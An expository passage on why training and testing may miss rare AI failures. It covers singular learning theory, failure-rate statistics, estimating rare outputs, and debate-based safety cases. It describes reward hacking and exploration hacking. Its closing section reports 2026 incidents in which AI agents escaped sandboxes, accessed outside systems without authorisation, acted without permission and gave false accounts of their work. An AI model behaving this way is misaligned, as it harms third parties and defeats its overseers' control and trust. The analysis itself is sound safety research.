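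Ordinary tests may not reveal a difference in how safely models behave. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model trained to hack rewards. It took part in every simulated version of several recent cyberattacks by AI agents, whereas the checkpoint it started from never did. Yet normal alignment evaluations barely distinguished the trained model from a safe one.

### Why training might prefer a simpler, less safe solution

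Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory offers one explanation of how training selects among solutions with similar losses. It applies to Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities as data arrive. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to argue that a model can turn out misaligned even if its training data specify the right behaviour perfectly.

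To find the probability of a solution, we add up the probabilities of all the parameter settings close to it. With n examples, the result is roughly $e^{-F}$, up to a factor shared by all solutions, where F is the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

Here L is the solution's average loss on the examples, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

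The second term reflects how precisely the parameters have to be set. If the losses of two settings differ by less than about 1/n, it is hard to tell from the data which is better. If the loss has an ordinary bowl shape in d parameters, the volume of settings with loss within about 1/n of the minimum shrinks like $n^{-d/2}$, which gives λ = d/2. If the loss is flat in some directions, more settings work equally well and λ is smaller. In this sense, a solution is simple if many slightly different parameter settings implement it.

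In an invented example, a simple but misaligned solution has a loss of 0.51 and λ = 10, and an aligned but more complex one has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 50.

| Examples n | F, simple and misaligned | F, complex and aligned | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 579 | 845 | misaligned |
| 10,000 | 5,192 | 5,461 | misaligned |
| 42,600 | 21,833 | 21,833 | neither |
| 100,000 | 51,115 | 50,576 | aligned |

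With little data, the simpler solution is preferred despite its higher loss. The aligned solution is preferred once n/log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, here 40/0.01 = 4,000.

If the two solutions have exactly the same loss, the aligned one never becomes the preferred one. Their free energies then differ by 40 log n, so more data strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. "Move right" and "get the coin" had the same loss as long as the coin was always at the end of the level.

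The two solutions may also differ in loss only on rare inputs. Suppose that the misaligned solution has a loss 1 higher than the aligned one on a millionth of all inputs and does equally well on the rest. With the same values of λ, the aligned solution then needs about 820 million examples to take over, of which about 820 are the rare inputs. In the first example, if the whole difference in loss came from 1% of the inputs, about 426 such inputs would have been enough. The outcome depends mainly on the number of informative examples, so collecting more of them is far more efficient than collecting more data of every kind. The CoinRun agents likewise improved greatly when only 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins.

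Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this reasoning to human values, which involve many exceptions and fine distinctions. A rule of thumb that gives the right answer on most training inputs may be much simpler than the intended behaviour. Training could then favour the rule of thumb for any realistic amount of data, even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. They add that compressing a trained model to run on a phone or a robot could make the problem worse, because compression gives up some accuracy to reduce complexity.

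The main objection is that developers do not train neural networks by Bayesian inference. SGD follows a single path from a particular starting point and need not end at the most probable solution. The choice of optimiser can also change which solution training finds, although the free energy does not depend on the optimiser. The formula is an approximation for large n that leaves out smaller terms. Nobody has measured λ for an aligned and a misaligned version of the same large model, so the claim that the safe solution is more complex remains a conjecture.

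Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD differs from Bayesian inference, but suggest that running SGD for more steps may be like giving Bayesian inference more examples. To support this, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a simple solution that also worked for new problems, then moved to a more complex one that relied on memorising the training problems.

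In that experiment, stopping early would have kept the solution that generalised better. In the argument about human values, the simple solution is the misaligned one, so stopping early would keep it and only longer training could replace it. So even if SGD does behave like Bayesian inference, a developer would need to know which solution is simpler before deciding whether stopping early makes a model safer.

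## How small must the errors be when failures are rare and serious?

To keep serious failures rarer than one in a million uses, a developer would have to bring the average loss closer to its minimum than it is in any large model today. Direct testing can establish a rate of one in a million at great expense, but it usually cannot establish a rate of one in a billion. Some methods estimate rarer failures from fewer tests, but so far they work only in limited settings. A developer therefore also has to limit the harm a failure can do, and sometimes has to stop training for reasons unrelated to the loss.

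### Why the average loss hides rare failures

Rare inputs hardly affect the average loss. If the loss is at most 10, a failure on one input in a million adds no more than 0.00001 to the average. Even making the optimiser 1.1 times faster would change Chinchilla's loss by about 300 times that amount. A developer who stops training when the loss improves by less than 0.001 per epoch will stop at the same point whether or not the model still has the failure.

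A change of 0.00001 is also hard to measure. If the loss on single examples has a standard deviation of 1, the average over n examples has a standard error of 1/√n. It takes 10 billion examples to bring that down to 0.00001.

We can also ask how low the average would have to be to rule out the failure. The best possible predictor has the lowest expected loss on every input, so a model's excess loss cannot be negative on any of them. If a failure means an excess of at least 10, Markov's inequality gives

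$$\text{probability of failure}\;\le\;\frac{\text{average excess risk}}{10}$$

Chinchilla's excess risk is about 0.156 nats per token by Epoch AI's refitted formula, so the inequality allows failures in up to 1.6% of contexts. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million would require an excess risk of 0.00001 nats per token. Shrinking the data term alone to that size would take about 40 billion times as much text as Chinchilla's training used, by the same formula. The formula can't be trusted so far from the runs it was fitted to, and the real failure rate is probably well below the bound. But no realistic reduction in average loss will provide the guarantee, and the inequality covers only failures that the loss measures.

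### What direct testing costs

Counting failures is much more efficient than watching the average. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean tests, at 95% confidence:

$$p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a billion uses, at the bound |
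|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A system that passes three million tests without a failure could still fail a thousand times in a billion uses. To be 95% confident that the system has at least a 95% chance of completing a billion uses without a failure, a developer would need about 58 billion tests, all without a failure.

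One failure in three million tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million. If the developer then retrains the model to fix the problem, testing has to start again, because the earlier tests were run on a different model.

Testing many checkpoints and keeping one that passes weakens the bound too. Suppose that each of 20 checkpoints fails on average once in a million uses. Each has a 5% chance of passing three million tests, so if each checkpoint is tested separately, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

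All these figures assume that the tests are independent draws from the distribution of real uses. A model that recognises tests or influences its own training breaks that assumption.

### Forecasting from the worst cases seen so far

A test that records only whether the model failed discards information. A language model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still have a small chance of answering it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance, called the elicitation probability, for each query in a small evaluation, then forecasts how high it will be for the worst query in a much larger deployment.

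Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the worst value among n queries. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

and they estimate the constants c and k from the ten highest-risk queries in the evaluation. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest of many random values tends to follow one of three families of distributions. The formula corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel family.

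In a hypothetical example, a developer measures the values in the first two rows of the table and forecasts the rest. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log Q by two thirds.

| Queries | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

None of the 1,000 test queries looks dangerous, but a deployment with a million queries would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 15 attempts.

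Jones and colleagues tried this on queries about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, so they could compare forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries with the true result for up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. Their method's average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72%. With 900 queries in the evaluation and 90,000 in the deployment, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten.

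They also asked a Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions that set up its role. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 0.05 on average. But the average error was 0.14 in the cases where no instruction in the evaluation had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

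Risk comes from the combined effect of many queries as well as from the worst one. A million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Forecasts of this combined risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations, but a billion uses is a million times more than 1,000 tests. Jones and colleagues think their method could extrapolate further, but checking this would take billions of queries. They also assume that deployment queries resemble evaluation queries. Users who keep changing their prompts until one works violate this assumption, and extrapolation cannot correct for that.

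### Estimating a probability from inside the model

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities too small for ordinary sampling. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice on random inputs. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs per case to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

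Two of the methods use importance sampling. The developer draws inputs that are likely to trigger the behaviour, then weights each one to correct for drawing it too often. Suppose a failure occurs on one input in a million, but on 10% of the inputs drawn this way. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00001. A sample of 1,000 inputs contains about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100/1,000 × 0.00001, or one in a million, with an error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million inputs to be as precise.

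Another method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), can estimate the probability of a behaviour without finding any input that triggers it. It records the model's activations, the numbers inside the model just before the output, and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded sets yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

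After Wu and Hilton corrected each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer would not have the true probabilities. Without the correction, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

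Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into stages. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of following the one before. The method's estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates and overestimates about equally, their method did better than QLD on the one- and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model may prefer the method that tends to overestimate the probability of failure.

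Researchers have begun to apply importance sampling to whole harmful replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to make harmful replies more likely by shifting the model's activations in a chosen direction. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes changing the model's weights instead, and warns of under-coverage, in which the altered model rarely produces some of the failures that matter.

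Suppose the invented example also has a second kind of failure, with a true probability of four in a million. If the altered distribution produces it only once in a million draws, its weight is 4. A sample of 1,000 almost always misses it, and the developer then estimates a total failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is five in a million. About once in a thousand attempts, the sample includes it and the estimate jumps to 0.4%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost all of them are too low.

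Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their setting is unrealistic. Each input token was independent of the others, and developers worry less about single tokens than about long sequences of actions. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that needs no samples, but only for wide, simple, untrained networks with random parameters.

A developer could also use a good estimate to help remove the failure, by training the model to lower the estimated probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which the developer searches for inputs that cause failures and trains on them. With QLD, the developer could train the model to lower the estimate without finding such inputs. But the estimate would then be a proxy objective, and the model may learn to lower it without failing less often.

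### What a safety case needs

When neither tests nor estimates can show that failures are rare enough, a developer can try to show that a few failures would not cause a disaster. This can be part of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

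The company trains the system through debates. One copy of the model argues for an answer, another assesses the argument, and a simulated human judge decides the outcome. The aim is a game in which honest answers earn the most reward. In use, the debates continue, and the company regularly retrains the system on the results. The argument depends on four claims, which correspond loosely to the errors discussed so far:

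| Claim | What has to be small |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies | Approximation and optimisation error |
| With those strategies, the system is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases | Specification gap |
| In use, this share does not rise above ε | Error from changes in the data |
| An error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Harm that a few errors can do |

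As with human annotators, more training averages out the judges' random mistakes but not their systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues expect reducing the systematic mistakes to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

The evidence for small optimisation error is also weak. A developer can see that the reward has stopped rising, but this may only mean that the model is not trying strategies that would earn more. Researchers call this exploration hacking when the model does it in a way that keeps training from reinforcing those strategies. The tolerance would then look small even though the true gap was large. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably.

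The acceptable error rate depends mostly on how many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose the system takes 10,000 actions per run, its errors are independent, and the developer wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of successful sabotage per run.

| Bad actions needed for sabotage | Largest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 1.3 in 10,000 |
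| 30 | 1.1 in 1,000 |

About 3,000 clean tests are enough to support the required rate if sabotage takes 30 bad actions, but the developer would need about 30 billion if it takes only one.

It also matters whether errors are independent. A system with an error rate of one in a thousand might make all its errors in one run out of a hundred, taking about 1,000 bad actions in that run. The average is the same as with independent errors, but the chance of at least 30 bad actions in a run is now 1%. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst about every error. They also propose resetting the isolated datacentre after each run, so that errors cannot build up across runs.

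Retraining during use reduces only part of the harm. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. Over T decisions, the total harm is at most, up to constant factors,

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 0.001, the term for slow correction is 10,000 after a million decisions and the term for a flawed objective is 1,000. After 10 billion decisions, they are 1 million and 10 million. The harm per decision from slow correction shrinks as learning continues, but the harm per decision from a flawed objective stays the same, so in a long deployment ε′ matters more than further optimisation.

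If a single decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the argument fails. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to settings where no single decision can do so, and they do not think current techniques can support a strong argument even there.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this line of work from the perspective of established safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers have mostly written theirs after development, to justify deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, moves closer to the older practice. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices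 and incident investigation. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI published these guidelines after its models caused a series of incidents before release. In the July attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI system broke out of a secured test environment. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also penetrated other companies' systems during tests. OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

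The classical split compares only the risks of finished models, so it leaves out any harm done during training. When models can run code and use networks while they train, another hour of training can do damage even if it lowers all three errors.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It used the time to secure and attack-test its training environments and expand monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold longer while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety framework. Under the new monitoring rules, staff had to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes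 that a serious alert was a false alarm.

On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to be offline used a flaw in the network settings to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further safeguards. In Buhl and colleagues' formula, a delay like the one before the run was stopped has the same effect as a large k, because the model can take many actions before anyone corrects it.

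Days later, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model, in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In internal tests, it sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done. But it was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authorised limits. More training towards persistence could therefore have improved the score on difficult tasks and made the model less safe.

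These faults were also much more common than one in a million, since ordinary internal tests would probably have missed rarer ones. Alignment training can greatly reduce such behaviour and still leave too much of it. For example, if it cut a failure rate from 10% to 0.1%, a billion uses would still produce a million failures.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the rules that followed. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, and it considers training frontier models responsible only if they have no live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually test the barriers by trying to break out. The arithmetic of rare failures applies to these tests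 too, since barriers that have withstood 1,000 independent attempts may still fail up to three times in the next thousand.
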